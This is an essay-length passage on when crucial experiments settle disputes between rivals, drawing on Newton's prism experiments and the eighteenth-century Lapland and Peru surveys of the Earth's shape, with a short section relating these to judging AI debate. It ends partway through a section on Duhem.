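# When Crucial Experiments Settle Disputes Between Committed Rivals, and What This Means for AI Debate

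## What would count as an experiment settling a dispute?

A crucial experiment is one for which two or more rival theories predict different results. The name comes from seventeenth-century England. The hope is that people who disagree about how some part of nature works can run such an experiment and drop whichever theory got the result wrong. Often, though, people on the losing side have agreed that the result occurred but kept their theory, sometimes for decent reasons. Before asking whether experiments settle disputes between committed rivals, it helps to know what such an experiment can rule out and what "settle" means.

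### From Bacon's fingerpost to Newton's prisms

The idea goes back to the English philosopher Francis Bacon. In *The New Organon* (1620), a book about how to investigate nature, he listed kinds of observation that deserve special weight. He called one kind "instances of the fingerpost" (*instantia crucis*, from the Latin for "cross"), after the signposts that stand where roads part. His first example is the tides. The sea might slosh from side to side like water in a basin, or it might rise and sink in place like water coming to the boil. If it sloshes, high water in one place must coincide with low water in another. Bacon had reports that Florida and Spain get high water at the same time, but the sloshing theory could still hold if water pouring in from another ocean raised both shores of the Atlantic together. The low water would then have to be in the Pacific. If Peru and China also had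 high water at that moment, there would be nowhere left for the low water, and the sloshing theory would have to be rejected. Bacon suggested checking this by asking the people of Panama and Lima.

*Experiment in Physics* (1998), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, credits Bacon with the claim that one ideal experiment can determine, alone, which of two hypotheses is correct. Bacon gave some grounds for this reading, since he also called his fingerposts "Decisive and Judicial", but he was more careful in his worked examples. At the end of his argument about the tides, he added that the conclusion holds if the Earth stands still, since on a turning Earth the water might pile up and fall back for other reasons. In his test of why a magnetised needle points north, only one of the two possible results would settle the question. The experimenter leaves an unmagnetised needle for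 about a week on a magnetic globe whose poles face east and west, then sets it on a pivot. If the needle swings to north and south, the Earth must be the cause. If it does not, Bacon concluded only that this cause was questionable and needed further inquiry.

Robert Hooke, who ran experiments for the Royal Society, turned the phrase into *experimentum crucis* in his *Micrographia* of 1665, where he argued against René Descartes's theory of colour. As Patricia Fara explains in *Newton shows the light* (2015), Descartes took light to be pressure passing through an invisible medium of tiny spheres, and colour to be the spin that the spheres pick up on the way, fast for red and slow for blue. Light that crosses a thin, flat flake of mica bends one way going in and bends back coming out, so on Descartes's account the second bend should undo the spin from the first and leave no colour. But Hooke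 had seen rainbow colours in such flakes. Ian Lawson, in a short account of Hooke's optics, notes that Hooke first used this result to reject the leading theory and only then proposed his own, which he tested with water-filled glass vessels.

Seven years later Isaac Newton, the phrase's most famous user, used it in *A Letter of Mr. Isaac Newton* (1672). Newton had passed sunlight through a small hole in his shutters and then through a prism. The accepted law of refraction led him to expect a round patch of light on the wall, but he got a coloured strip about five times as long as it was wide. The light spread over 2 degrees 49 minutes, while his calculation gave about 31 minutes. He checked and dismissed several ordinary explanations, such as the thickness of the glass and the size of the hole, and then set up his *experimentum crucis*. He placed a board with a small hole right behind the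 prism, and a second such board about 12 feet away, which let through only a small part of the coloured strip. Behind the second board, another prism bent that light again before it reached the wall. Newton then slowly turned the first prism so that different parts of the strip passed through the second hole in turn. The second prism bent most the light that the first had bent most. Because the two holes stayed in place, every part of the strip struck the second prism at the same angle, so the difference had to lie in the light itself. Newton concluded that sunlight is a mixture of rays that bend by different amounts.

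Hooke replied within a week, with a good example of how a committed opponent handles a crucial experiment. He accepted the observations, having found the same in "many hundreds of trials", but denied that they showed which theory was right. In his view white light is a simple pulse, and refraction disturbs it into colours. The colours need not be in the sunlight beforehand, any more than the notes of an organ are in the air of the bellows. He wrote that he would be very glad to meet an *experimentum crucis* that could "divorce" him from his hypothesis, but that his hypothesis explained this one just as well as Newton's did, as would two or three others he could name. Newton maintained that the experiment was crucial. The Newton Project's *Catalogue Entry* for his answer lists "That the Experimentum Crucis is such" among its headings.

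If Hooke's theory really implied the same result, the experiment was not a crucial test between his theory and Newton's, however striking it was. Fara reports that other critics soon raised a similar worry, pointing out that it was unclear which two hypotheses Newton was separating. But it is much easier to say afterwards that a theory can accommodate a result than to derive the result from it, and Hooke did only the first. His reply describes how a pulse might split at a glass surface, but it never works out how far a second prism should bend each part.

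### Crucial and decisive

*Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments*, a chapter by the Argentine philosopher Alejandro Cassini, mainly argues that philosophers have confused crucial experiments with decisive ones. The confusion comes partly from ordinary usage, in which "crucial" means "decisive". Cassini notes that standard dictionaries treat the two words as synonyms or define one by the other. *Crucial Experiments* (2026), an article in the journal *Philosophy Compass*, draws the same distinction. A crucial experiment tests two or more rival theories and, if it succeeds, confirms one and refutes the others. It need not refute every conceivable rival or end the dispute. The result of a decisive experiment also leaves no reasonable way to keep the losing theory.

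"Confirm" and "refute" have a thin, technical meaning here. On the simple deductive account of testing, a result E confirms a hypothesis H if H implies E, and refutes H if H implies that E will not happen. An experiment is then crucial between H₁ and H₂ when

H₁ implies E, and H₂ implies not-E.

In this sense, anyone who runs the experiment and sees E has confirmed H₁ and refuted H₂. A defender of H₂ can still question whether H₂ implied not-E, as Hooke did, or whether E happened.

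The distinction matters because, according to Cassini (2023) in *Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments*, most philosophers of science neglected crucial experiments after accepting the French physicist Pierre Duhem's argument that they cannot exist. Cassini holds that this argument has force only against decisive experiments. In an earlier paper, *Crucial Experiments Vindicated*, Cassini (2015) argued that people can describe the result of a crucial experiment in terms that favour neither theory. Hooke and Newton's dispute fits this well, since they agreed about where the light fell on the wall but disagreed about what it implied.

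The distinction also means that an experiment is crucial relative to a list of rivals, and the list can change. In 1851 the French physicist Hippolyte Fizeau measured how moving water affects the speed of light passing through it. According to the notes to *Reinterpreting Crucial Experiments*, Albert Einstein regarded this from 1910 as a crucial experiment in favour of special relativity, a theory that appeared more than fifty years after Fizeau's measurement.

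All this seems right, but it makes the existence of crucial experiments a fairly modest claim, since nobody doubts that rival theories sometimes predict different things. People usually want a crucial experiment to end the dispute, and whether it can depends on what "reasonable" means in the definition of a decisive experiment. Supporters of a losing theory can nearly always find some way to keep it, and it is hard to tell when a fair-minded person would no longer take any of the ways that remain.

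### What else has to be true

Most of those ways out involve auxiliary assumptions, which are the assumptions, besides the theory under test, that one needs to derive the prediction.

Suppose two flatmates come home after a fortnight away, and one of them suspects that a long power cut has spoiled the food in the freezer. Before they left, the other had frozen a cup of water and laid a coin on top of the ice. A long power cut would have melted the ice and let the coin sink, but they find the coin still on top. The two views predicted different results, so this was a crucial experiment, and the suspicious flatmate has lost. He could still reply that the cup may have stood in the coldest corner and stayed frozen while the fish by the door thawed, or that the neighbour who watered the plants may have found the coin at the bottom and put it back on top. Each reply absorbs the result, which means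 that it keeps his position by giving up something else the prediction relied on.

Some replies are better than others, and the flatmates can check them by asking the neighbour and looking at the oven clock, which flashes after a power cut. If the neighbour denies touching the freezer and the clock has kept time, the coin is about as decisive as household evidence gets, although the suspicious flatmate could still say that the clock has a hidden battery and the neighbour is lying.

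Cassini points out that experimenters use this background knowledge to describe and interpret a result, but the experiment does not test it. Any of it can come into dispute later, and in Newton's case some of it did. Newton also claimed that a properly separated ray keeps its colour however often it is refracted. Edmé Mariotte, a skilled French experimenter, tried the two-prism arrangement and found that violet light from the first prism came out of the second with other colours in it (Iliffe 2025, *French Newtonianism*). Anthony Lucas, at the Jesuit college in Liège, reported much the same. These results would show that Newton was wrong if the first prism had separated the colours cleanly, but not if it had let a little stray light through with the violet. Newton told his critics that they had the wrong kind of prism, but Fara objects that he seemed to count a prism as the right kind when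 it showed that he was right.

Rivals can escape this circle by checking the assumption in a way that does not depend on the disputed result. *Experiment in Physics* describes several ways to do this: seeing whether the apparatus reproduces something already known, looking for the same effect with a different sort of instrument, or ruling out the plausible sources of error one at a time. Newton had done a check like this for one assumption. To find out whether flaws in the glass were stretching his patch of light, he put a second prism, reversed, behind the first. Flaws should have made the distortion worse, but the light came out round again, as regular as if it had passed through no glass. He offered nothing comparable for the quality of prism that others needed until *Opticks* in 1704, where, as Fara notes, he gave full specifications of the glass and the arrangements.

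### Four things "settled" can mean

Did Newton's experiment settle the dispute about colours? The answer depends on which of these one has in mind:

1. The field converges: most people who work on the subject come to accept one answer.
2. The named opponents concede: the particular people who argued for the losing answer say that they were wrong.
3. The narrow question is answered: there is now a well-supported answer to the specific thing the experiment measured.
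4. The broad theory behind the losing answer falls: people give up the larger picture of the world that made the losing answer attractive.

The field did converge, but slowly. Mariotte published his results in 1681, and by Iliffe's account they helped to keep French natural philosophers away from Newton's optics for almost three decades. Better demonstrations changed this. In 1715 members of the French Academy of Sciences visited London, where John Desaguliers, whom Newton had coached, showed them a single colour passing unchanged through one prism after another. The visitors were already well disposed to Newton, so calling them converts would be too strong. Experimenters in France then got the same results, and by the early 1720s, half a century after the letter, French scholars had largely accepted the theory.

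Among the original opponents, Hooke kept his hypothesis in his reply to the experiment, and he died in 1703, before the French were persuaded. Mariotte concluded in his treatise that Newton's theory was false. Newton ended the exchange with Lucas in 1678. This kind of convergence can happen even if the first critics never change their minds, because younger and undecided people can change theirs.

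Newton was right on the narrow question of whether the rays in sunlight differ in how far a prism bends them, and his answer survived later changes of mind about what light is. But people could accept it and keep their broader theories. The French philosopher Nicolas Malebranche explained light as vibrations in a fluid full of tiny whirlpools. In 1712 he accepted that each simple ray has its own degree of bending, citing Newton's experiments, and kept the vibrations and the whirlpools. Iliffe writes that most French natural philosophers went on explaining the motions of the planets by vortices or fluids through the first half of the eighteenth century. The argument over whether the Earth is flattened or elongated at the poles took place within this larger quarrel between the followers of Descartes and of Newton.

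### Why a judge of AI debate would care

AI debate is a proposed way of supervising AI systems on questions where the supervisor knows less than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers, and a less capable judge, human or AI, picks the winner. The judge cannot check everything the two sides bring up, so the debaters are supposed to narrow their disagreement until it depends on one small statement, the final claim, which the judge can check directly. That check serves as the crucial experiment, and the judge needs it to be close to decisive. If the losing debater can always blame an auxiliary assumption, the judge has to decide whether the excuse is a good one, on a subject both debaters know better. The judge also cannot rely on most of what "settled" meant for Newton's optics, because a debater trained to win has little reason to concede, and the judge cannot wait fifty years for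 a field to converge. The judge can hope for an answer to a narrow question and some assurance that the larger dispute depends on it.

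## What did the Lapland and Peru measurements settle?

In the 1730s the French Academy of Sciences faced the kind of narrow question a debate judge would hope for, which was whether the Earth is flattened (shorter from pole to pole than across the equator) or elongated. Newton's followers thought it was flattened, while Jacques Cassini of the Paris Observatory thought it was elongated. Both sides agreed that comparing the length of a degree of latitude in different places would show who was right, and the Academy sent expeditions to Lapland and Peru to measure it. By 1740 the Academy had largely accepted, correctly, that the Earth is flattened. But the Lapland measurement, which did the most to persuade it, contained an error larger than the true difference between the length of a degree in Lapland and in France.

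### Why Newton and Huygens expected a flattened Earth

The first clue came in the early 1670s, when the French astronomer Jean Richer took a pendulum clock to Cayenne, about five degrees north of the equator. Miguel Ohnesorge's *How Newton Derived the Shape of Earth* (American Physical Society, 2022) reports that the clock lost about two and a half minutes a day there. Gravity therefore had to be weaker in Cayenne than in Paris. The Dutch physicist Christiaan Huygens attributed this to the Earth's spin, which pushes things outward most strongly at the equator, where it cancels about 1/289 of their weight.

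Newton used the same fact to work out the Earth's shape, as Isaac Todhunter explains in *A History of the Mathematical Theories of Attraction* (1873). Newton imagined two narrow channels of water running to the Earth's centre, one from a pole and the other from the equator. If the Earth was once fluid and has settled, the two columns of water must press equally hard where they meet. The Earth's spin offsets part of the equatorial column's weight, so that column has to be longer.

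To find out how much longer, Newton tried a body with an equatorial radius of 101 and a polar radius of 100, in which every particle attracts every other. He calculated that the total pull on the equatorial column would exceed the pull on the polar one in the ratio 505 to 501. The columns would then balance only if the spin cancelled 4 parts in 505 of the pull. The Earth's spin cancels just 1 part in 289, so he scaled the bulge down in proportion:

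1/100 × (1/289) ÷ (4/505) ≈ 1/229.

The equatorial radius therefore exceeds the polar radius by 1/229 of the polar radius, which is 1/230 of the equatorial one. This second fraction is the flattening,

f = (a − b)/a,

where a is the equatorial radius and b the polar radius. An elongated Earth has a negative f.

Huygens read Newton's *Principia* and published his own calculation in 1690. He liked the balancing columns, but he did not believe that all particles of matter attract one another. He thought that very fine, fast-moving matter swirled around the Earth and pushed heavy bodies down, and he treated gravity as equally strong at every distance from the centre. This gave him a flattening of 1/578. Todhunter shows that almost any pull aimed at a single central point leads to nearly the same number. So someone could expect a flattened Earth without accepting Newton's gravitation, and the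 two theories' predictions for the Earth's shape differed only in the amount of flattening.

### A survey that pointed the other way

A degree of latitude is the distance a traveller has to go north or south for the vertical, the direction of a hanging plumb line, to turn by one degree. Lequeux (2020), in *Geodetic Arcs, Pendulums and the Shape of the Earth*, describes how surveyors measured it. They laid rods end to end along a baseline of some kilometres, then measured the angles of a chain of triangles built on it and calculated the other distances. They found the difference in latitude by measuring how far from the point overhead the same star passed at each end of the chain. Jean Picard did this north of Paris and in 1671 published a length of 57,060 toises for the degree, with a toise being about 1.949 metres.

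Jacques Cassini and his father, Jean-Dominique, extended Picard's line to the southern and northern edges of France, finishing in 1718. The southern part covered a little over 6 degrees and averaged 57,097 toises per degree, while the northern part covered a little over 2 degrees and averaged 56,960. The degrees seemed to shorten northward, and in a 1720 book Jacques Cassini concluded that the Earth is elongated by about 1 part in 95.

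On a flattened Earth, degrees lengthen northward, because the surface curves more gently near the poles and a traveller there has to go further before the vertical turns by a degree. On an elongated Earth, the surface curves more sharply near the poles, so degrees shorten. It is easy to get this backwards by picturing the degree as an angle at the centre of the Earth, which would make degrees longest at the points furthest from the centre. John Keill, later professor of astronomy at Oxford, made this mistake in 1698 while accusing a German writer, who had the geometry right, of "prodigious stupidity and carelessness". The Academy made it too in its summary of the Cassinis' early results, where it concluded that the shortening degrees meant a flattened Earth. More recently, Papadopoulos (2022), in *Clairaut, Euler and the figure of the Earth*, has Jacques Cassini's degrees lengthening northward,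 the reverse of the figures in Cassini's book.

Everyone agreed that gravity is weaker near the equator, which was a problem for the view that the Earth is elongated. On an elongated Earth the equator is closer to the centre than the poles are, so one would expect gravity to be stronger there. In 1720 Jean-Jacques Mairan, a follower of Descartes, suggested that the Earth had started out even longer and that its spin had only partly shortened it. He also proposed a new law, on which gravity is weaker where the Earth's surface is less curved. An elongated Earth curves most sharply at the poles, so this law made gravity strongest there, as he needed.

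Mairan did not calculate the size of the effect, but an opponent, John Desaguliers, did. Desaguliers, who had shown Newton's colour experiments to the French visitors in 1715, found that on Mairan's law a pendulum beating seconds in Paris would have to be shortened by nearly an inch to beat seconds at the equator. In *A Dissertation concerning the Figure of the Earth* (1724), he objected that "what proves too much, proves nothing at all", since the predicted shortening was about five times the observed amount.

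Ten years later the Swiss mathematician Johann Bernoulli shared an Academy prize for an essay that derived an elongated Earth from whirlpools of fine matter, and congratulated himself on how well this shape agreed with Cassini's measurements. Todhunter remarks that people who used such whirlpools "could easily arrive at any result they pleased". That seems fair, since Huygens had already combined swirling matter with a flattened Earth. Measuring the Earth could therefore decide between Newton's flattened shape and Jacques Cassini's elongated one, but it could not refute whirlpools in general.

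Newton's side also had to deal with a contrary result, because the best survey available conflicted with the *Principia* for almost two decades. Newton replied in the 1713 edition that an elongated Earth would have consequences that observers did not find. He dropped that paragraph in 1726 but kept his prediction.

### How large a difference was there to find?

How much should the length of a degree change across France? A north-south section through a slightly flattened Earth is an ellipse, and its radius of curvature at latitude φ is

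ρ = a(1 − e²) / (1 − e² sin²φ)^(3/2), with e² = 1 − b²/a² ≈ 2f.

Because f is tiny, one can expand this and ignore f² and higher powers. The denominator then contributes a factor of 1 + 3f sin²φ. A degree is π/180 of the radius of curvature, so its length L grows with latitude as

L(φ) ≈ L₀ (1 + 3f sin²φ),

where L₀ is the length at the equator, roughly 56,750 toises.

With the modern flattening of about 1/298, a degree grows by about 570 toises between the equator and the pole. The increase is roughly proportional to the squared sine of the latitude, which is 0.84 at the Lapland site, near 66 degrees north, 0.58 between Paris and Amiens, and almost zero in Peru. So the Lapland degree should exceed the Peru degree by about 480 toises, but the Paris degree by only about 150.

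An arc-second, 1/3600 of a degree, is the angle a small coin covers at four kilometres, and it corresponds to about 16 toises on the ground. An error of ten arc-seconds in a one-degree arc is enough to hide the difference in the length of a degree between Paris and Lapland, while hiding the difference between Peru and Lapland takes an error of thirty.

The French survey had a much smaller difference to detect. The midpoints of its two parts lie only about four degrees of latitude apart, and the formula makes the northern degree just 42 toises longer than the southern one. Because the northern arc was short, each arc-second of error in its total angle changed its degree by about 7 toises, so an error of six arc-seconds could cancel the whole difference. Todhunter doubted the implication in Jacques Cassini's book that the instruments measured angles to the second. The surveyors had observed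 the stars with different instruments at the two ends of France, and the northern instrument had a known fault of 3 arc-seconds in every degree. They also worked before anyone understood the aberration of light, a yearly shift in the apparent positions of stars caused by the Earth's motion. They sensibly compared observations from the same season, which would have removed some of the error from aberration.

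People noticed the problem at the time. The Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography's *Cassini De Thury, César-François* (2008) credits Giovanni Poleni, a professor at Padua, with showing in 1733 that the possible errors were as large as the differences between the French degrees, so a more careful survey might reverse the result. But in Todhunter's account, a French journal printed extracts from a letter of Poleni's, and the journal's editor added the attack on the survey's accuracy. Jacques Cassini answered that he had set aside observations made with small instruments in favour of better ones made with larger instruments. This was reasonable, but it did not show that the better observations were accurate enough.

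Poleni had also suggested measuring degrees of longitude, and Jacques Cassini did. These degrees should be shorter on an elongated Earth than on a sphere, and in 1733 he found the degree near Saint-Malo to be 1,037 toises too short. The next year he found a shortfall of 679 toises on a line to Strasbourg. His son, César-François Cassini de Thury, then found shortfalls of about 300 toises near Brest and 781 near Nantes. He placed the two towns at almost the same latitude, so the two figures should have been nearly equal. The disagreement among the results should have been a warning, even though they all favoured an elongated Earth. On the real Earth the degree at Saint-Malo is about 100 toises longer than on Cassini's sphere, so the results were wrong by several times the size of the effect.

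A better plan was to make the expected difference bigger. Desaguliers had already suggested measuring one degree at the equator and another far to the north, perhaps on the frozen Baltic. In 1733 members of the Academy seriously proposed the equatorial measurement, and in May 1735 Pierre Bouguer, Charles-Marie de La Condamine and Louis Godin left for a part of Peru that is now in Ecuador. Soon afterwards the Academy decided to send a party to the Arctic too.

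### The Lapland degree

Pierre-Louis de Maupertuis, one of the few open Newtonians in the Academy, led the northern party. The mathematicians Alexis Clairaut and Charles Camus went with him, as did the astronomers Pierre Le Monnier and Anders Celsius and a priest, Réginald Outhier, who had worked on one of Jacques Cassini's surveys. They left Paris in April 1736.

The two sides predicted very different lengths for a degree of latitude in Lapland. Newton's last table of degrees implies about 57,260 toises at the latitude of the site, while Jacques Cassini's ellipse gave about 56,440. The gap of about 800 toises corresponds to fifty arc-seconds, and even hurried observers with a good instrument could hope to keep their error smaller than that.

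The party worked along the river Tornio, between the town of Tornio and Kittis, a hill about 107 kilometres to the north. Through the summer they measured the angles between signals on the hilltops. In October and November they observed a star that passed almost overhead at both ends of the line. They used a zenith sector made by George Graham of London, a nine-foot telescope that swung across a small graduated arc, on which a plumb line marked the vertical. In December they measured a baseline of over 14 kilometres on the frozen river. Two teams measured it independently with wooden rods, and their totals differed by four inches.

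The whole line measured 55,023½ toises and spanned just under 57½ arc-minutes of latitude. A full degree was therefore 57,438 toises, almost 1,000 more than Jacques Cassini's theory predicted. The size of the difference astonished the party, who kept it secret and spent part of the winter recalculating the triangles in other combinations. In March and April they observed the latitudes again with a different star. After corrections, the two stars gave angles that differed by 3.5 arc-seconds, or about 55 toises.

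Maupertuis announced the result in Paris on 13 November 1737. Voltaire congratulated him on having flattened both the poles and the Cassinis.

### How the Cassinis replied

The argument continued after the announcement. In a letter of December 1737, which Papadopoulos quotes, Voltaire described a small civil war in Paris, with the "Cassinists" rising against Maupertuis.

Jacques Cassini complained that Maupertuis's party had not reversed the sector at each station. The zero mark on a sector may be slightly out of place, which makes every reading too large or too small by the same amount. An observer can detect this by turning the instrument to face the other way and observing the star again, because the error then changes sign. Celsius replied that the party had no need to do this, since they wanted only the difference between the readings at Tornio and Kittis, and a constant error cancels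 when one is subtracted from the other. He added that Graham's instrument was excellent, and he attacked both the astronomy and the triangles of the old French survey.

Celsius's argument is correct if the sector's zero mark never moved. But the party carried the sector more than a hundred kilometres between the two stations, and reversing it at each end would have shown whether the journey had shifted the mark. Jacques Cassini had identified a real auxiliary assumption that nobody had checked. How much such a doubt should weaken a result depends on how probable the fault is.

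In 1739 Maupertuis and his colleagues used the same sector to observe the latitudes at the ends of Picard's old arc between Paris and Amiens. Using Picard's figure for the distance, they obtained a degree of 57,183 toises, still 255 shorter than the one in Lapland. That supported a flattened Earth, but reusing the sector was not much of a check if the sector was at fault.

The more convincing work came from the Cassinis' own side. The Lapland measurement had not changed Jacques Cassini's mind, but his son Cassini de Thury admitted that it cast doubt on the family's survey. In 1739 and 1740 he and the astronomer Nicolas-Louis de Lacaille surveyed the line through France again, and according to the Complete Dictionary of Scientific Biography, Lacaille seems to have done the essential part. They laid out a new baseline near Picard's and measured it five times. Cassini de Thury asked the Academy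 to send witnesses for the last measurement, and it sent Clairaut, Camus and Le Monnier, who had all been on the Lapland expedition.

The new survey reversed the old result. Cassini de Thury reported that a degree was 57,081½ toises long in the north of France and 57,048 in the south, and wrote that this favoured flattening. The difference of about 33 toises is close to the roughly 40 that the formula gives with the modern value for the flattening.

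The figures for the northern arc, from Paris to Dunkirk, suggest that the first survey went wrong mainly in measuring latitude. Between the two surveys the arc's length changed by only 54 toises, but its difference in latitude fell by 14 arc-seconds. That correction to the angle accounts for about 100 of the 121 toises by which the northern degree grew, so the critics of 1733 had been right to worry about the instruments. Some historians instead blamed Picard's baseline, which turned out to be about 6 toises too long. Todhunter points out that the baseline cannot be the cause, because Jacques Cassini had calculated both the northern and southern distances from it, and an error there would stretch both in proportion.

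This resurvey deserves more weight than accounts of the dispute usually give it. It did not depend on the Lapland observations, it covered the same ground as the evidence for an elongated Earth, and Cassini de Thury, who reported it, had strong family reasons to hope for the opposite result. He publicly took responsibility for the conclusion in a book of 1744, then stopped arguing about the subject and mapped France. His father, who lived until 1756, never gave up the belief that the Earth was elongated.

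By then few others shared his view. In 1744 the mathematician Jean d'Alembert wrote that nobody could doubt the flattening after the northern measurements, which Cassini de Thury's survey had confirmed. Todhunter dates general acceptance of the flattening to 1740. Descartes's larger theory lasted longer. In the Academy's 1740 prize competition on the tides, one of the four published essays still explained them by his whirlpools. In another, the Swiss mathematician Leonhard Euler calculated with Newton's attraction but supposed that a subtle fluid caused it.

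### Peru, and the error in Lapland

The expedition to Peru was the better of the two tests, but its results came too late to decide the dispute. Earthquakes and other troubles delayed it, its leaders quarrelled, and it finished measuring only in 1743. The Academy heard the results on 14 November 1744, seven years and a day after Maupertuis's announcement. According to Visitors to Lapland's *The results*, a page on a Finnish website about the northern expedition, a degree near the equator came to 56,737 toises. This was some 700 toises less than in Lapland and over 300 less than in France. Lequeux writes that the Peru results later proved very reliable, while those from Lapland suffered from haste.

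There had been early signs of trouble with the Lapland figure. In 1738 Clairaut published a theorem that connects the shape of the Earth to the strength of gravity on it. It holds for a slightly flattened, spinning Earth made of layers whose density may vary with depth. If g is the strength of gravity, the theorem says

f + (g at the pole − g at the equator) / (g at the equator) = 2 × 1/230.

The party had also timed a pendulum in Lapland, where it gained 59 seconds a day compared with Paris. From this Clairaut got a value above 1/230 for the second term on the left. The measured degrees gave a flattening above 1/230 too, so the sum of the two was too large. Clairaut, who had helped make the measurements, admitted the disagreement and said he would wait for Peru. There were reports that Maupertuis was unhappy with his work and had offered to pay for a repeat.

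In 1801–03 the Swedish astronomer Jöns Svanberg surveyed the valley again with twice as many measuring points and found a degree of 57,196 toises. Visitors to Lapland's *Later research* puts Maupertuis's overestimate at 209 toises, though subtracting Svanberg's published figure from Maupertuis's gives 242. Either error is larger than the 150 toises by which the Lapland degree really exceeds the one near Paris.

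The same page reports that the Finnish surveyor Yrjö Leinberg tried to find the causes in 1928. He attributed 1.43 arc-seconds to the triangles, 0.96 to the bending of starlight by the air and 2.41 to a tilt of the plumb line, which Maupertuis could not have known about. (The website prints some of these figures as minutes, but they add up to its total only as seconds.) By far the largest error, 7.87 arc-seconds, came from the sector, whose zero had shifted in transport. The total of 12.67 arc-seconds corresponds to about 200 toises.

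If Leinberg was right, Jacques Cassini had identified the biggest error in the operation. Leinberg's explanation is uncertain, partly because he was reconstructing a fault almost two centuries old. It also doesn't easily explain why the spring observations, for which the party carried the sector in the opposite direction, gave nearly the same wrong angle as the autumn ones. But Svanberg's figure shows that there was a large error somewhere, and the missing reversals were a sensible place to look for it.

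The table shows how the choice of measurements changes the flattening that follows from the formula. The true value is about 1/298.

| Degrees compared (toises) | Difference | Flattening implied |
|---|---|---|
| Lapland 57,438 and Paris–Amiens 57,183, with Picard's baseline | 255 | 1/178 |
| Lapland 57,438 and Paris–Amiens 57,074, with the new baseline | 364 | 1/123 |
| Lapland 57,438 and Peru 56,737 | 701 | 1/205 |
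| Paris–Amiens 57,074 and Peru 56,737 | 337 | about 1/290 |
| Svanberg's Lapland 57,196 and Peru 56,737 | 459 | about 1/312 |

The comparison between France and Peru, which does not use the Lapland measurement, comes close to the truth. The Peru arc was also about three degrees long, so any error in its latitudes affected the length of a degree only a third as much as it would have on a one-degree arc.

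Maupertuis's result was strong evidence against the particular ellipse in Jacques Cassini's book. Even after subtracting the 242-toise error, the Lapland degree is about 750 toises longer than that ellipse allows. The result was much weaker evidence against the idea that the Earth is elongated at all. Maupertuis got the direction right partly because his error happened to exaggerate the flattening. An error of the same size in the other direction would have given a Lapland degree of about 56,950 toises, shorter than the one near Paris, and he might have concluded that the Earth is elongated.

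Jacques Cassini was wrong about the Earth's shape, though he had good reason to ask for a better measurement. His objection was not evidence that the Earth is elongated. By 1744 he needed separate faults in the Lapland measurement, his son's resurvey and the Peru measurement, each large enough to make an elongated Earth look flattened. That position was much harder to defend than an objection to one sector. Other losing sides have held out in different ways, which a later section compares.

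### What stayed open

Flattening alone could not vindicate Newton's theory of gravity, because Huygens had predicted it too. The amount of flattening could distinguish the theories, but only with more work, because Newton had calculated 1/230 by assuming that the Earth is equally dense throughout. Clairaut showed that a denser centre would usually reduce the flattening, not increase it as Newton had thought. If nearly all the attraction came from the centre and weakened with the square of the distance, the flattening would fall to 1/577, almost the same as Huygens's figure. Newton's theory therefore allowed a range of values, depending on an auxiliary assumption about the density of rock too deep to reach.

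Clairaut's theorem made a test possible because it holds whatever the density of the layers. On Huygens's assumption of a constant pull, the two terms on its left-hand side add up to about 1/193, whereas Newton's theory requires 1/115. Observers could measure one term with surveys and the other with pendulums, and check whether the sum was 1/115. A flattening well above 1/577 would then be a sign that matter throughout the Earth attracts, not just its centre.

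The measurements took a long time to become good enough. In 1755 the Jesuit astronomer Roger Boscovich, who had measured an arc in Italy, compared it with the others then available and found that different pairs gave different flattenings, so no single ellipse fitted them all. At the end of the century, the French surveyors who established the length of the metre used a flattening of 1/335, from gravity measurements. Pierre-Simon Laplace later derived 1/305 from the motion of the Moon. According to Ohnesorge's APS article, the major estimates converged only by 1909, on 1/f = 297.6 ± 0.9, which implied an Earth denser towards the centre.

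Ohnesorge follows the philosopher George Smith, who argues that the Earth's shape and the variation of gravity over its surface gave the *Principia* its only test of whether gravity acts between all particles of matter. On Smith's reading, Newton expected measurements to agree more closely as people used his theory to correct assumptions such as uniform density, though he did not expect his first figure to be right. Over two centuries, the measurements did draw closer together. In 1926 the Viennese astronomer Samuel Oppenheim judged the result overwhelming evidence for Newtonian gravity on Earth. The Academy had agreed that the Earth is flattened about three years after Maupertuis's return, but working out what the flattening implied about gravity took until the twentieth century.

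## Can logic force the losing side to give up?

By 1744 Jacques Cassini could keep his view that the Earth was elongated only by supposing that three separate surveys were all badly wrong. That was unreasonable but not self-contradictory. In *Physical Theory and Experiment*, part of a 1906 book, the French physicist Pierre Duhem gave two reasons why logic alone cannot force the losing side to give up. One is that a failed prediction does not show which of the assumptions behind it is false. The other is that refuting a theory does not prove its rival, because both may be wrong.

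### Which assumption is to blame?

Suppose that a theory T implies an observation O, and O does not happen. Then T is false:

If T, then O. Not O. Therefore, not T.

Nobody disputes this inference. But Duhem pointed out that a theory in physics rarely implies an observation by itself. To get a prediction, physicists have to add auxiliary assumptions, A, about their instruments, the surroundings and other parts of physics. The inference is then

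If T and A, then O. Not O. Therefore, not both T and A.

So T is false, or something in A is false, or both. Since A is usually a long list, there are many claims one could blame.

*The Duhem Thesis and the Quine Thesis* (Gillies, 1993) illustrates this with the planets. Newton's laws of motion and gravity imply where Uranus will be tonight only when combined with auxiliary assumptions, such as how many planets there are and that only gravity acts on them. In the 1840s Uranus was straying from its calculated path. The astronomers John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier blamed the assumption about the number of planets and worked out where an extra one would have to be. In 1846 observers found Neptune less than a degree from the predicted place. Le Verrier tried the same approach with Mercury, whose orbit rotates faster than Newton's theory allows, by about 41 arc-seconds a century. He proposed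 a planet even closer to the Sun, called Vulcan, but nobody could find it. In 1915 Einstein's general theory of relativity gave a figure of 42.89 arc-seconds, well within the error of the measurement. Mercury's discrepancy had looked much like Uranus's, but it came from an error in Newton's theory rather than in an auxiliary assumption.

One of Duhem's examples shows that rescuing a hypothesis from a failed prediction can be respectable. In polarised light the vibration has one direction, and Franz Neumann had proposed that this direction is parallel to what opticians call the plane of polarisation. Otto Wiener calculated that, if Neumann was right, a beam reflected from glass at 45 degrees should interfere with the incoming beam and produce light and dark bands. He looked for the bands on a photographic plate, found none, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed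 that the brightness of light depends on the vibration's kinetic energy. The mathematician Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's proposal fits this result if brightness depends instead on the energy stored in the medium as it deforms.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose a patient from symptoms that affect the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and examine each wheel.

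### Light in air and water

Duhem's most famous example is an experiment that was supposed to settle what light is. Newton, and later Pierre-Simon Laplace and Jean-Baptiste Biot, held the emission theory, in which light consists of tiny, fast projectiles. Huygens, Thomas Young and Augustin Fresnel thought light was a wave in an invisible medium called the ether.

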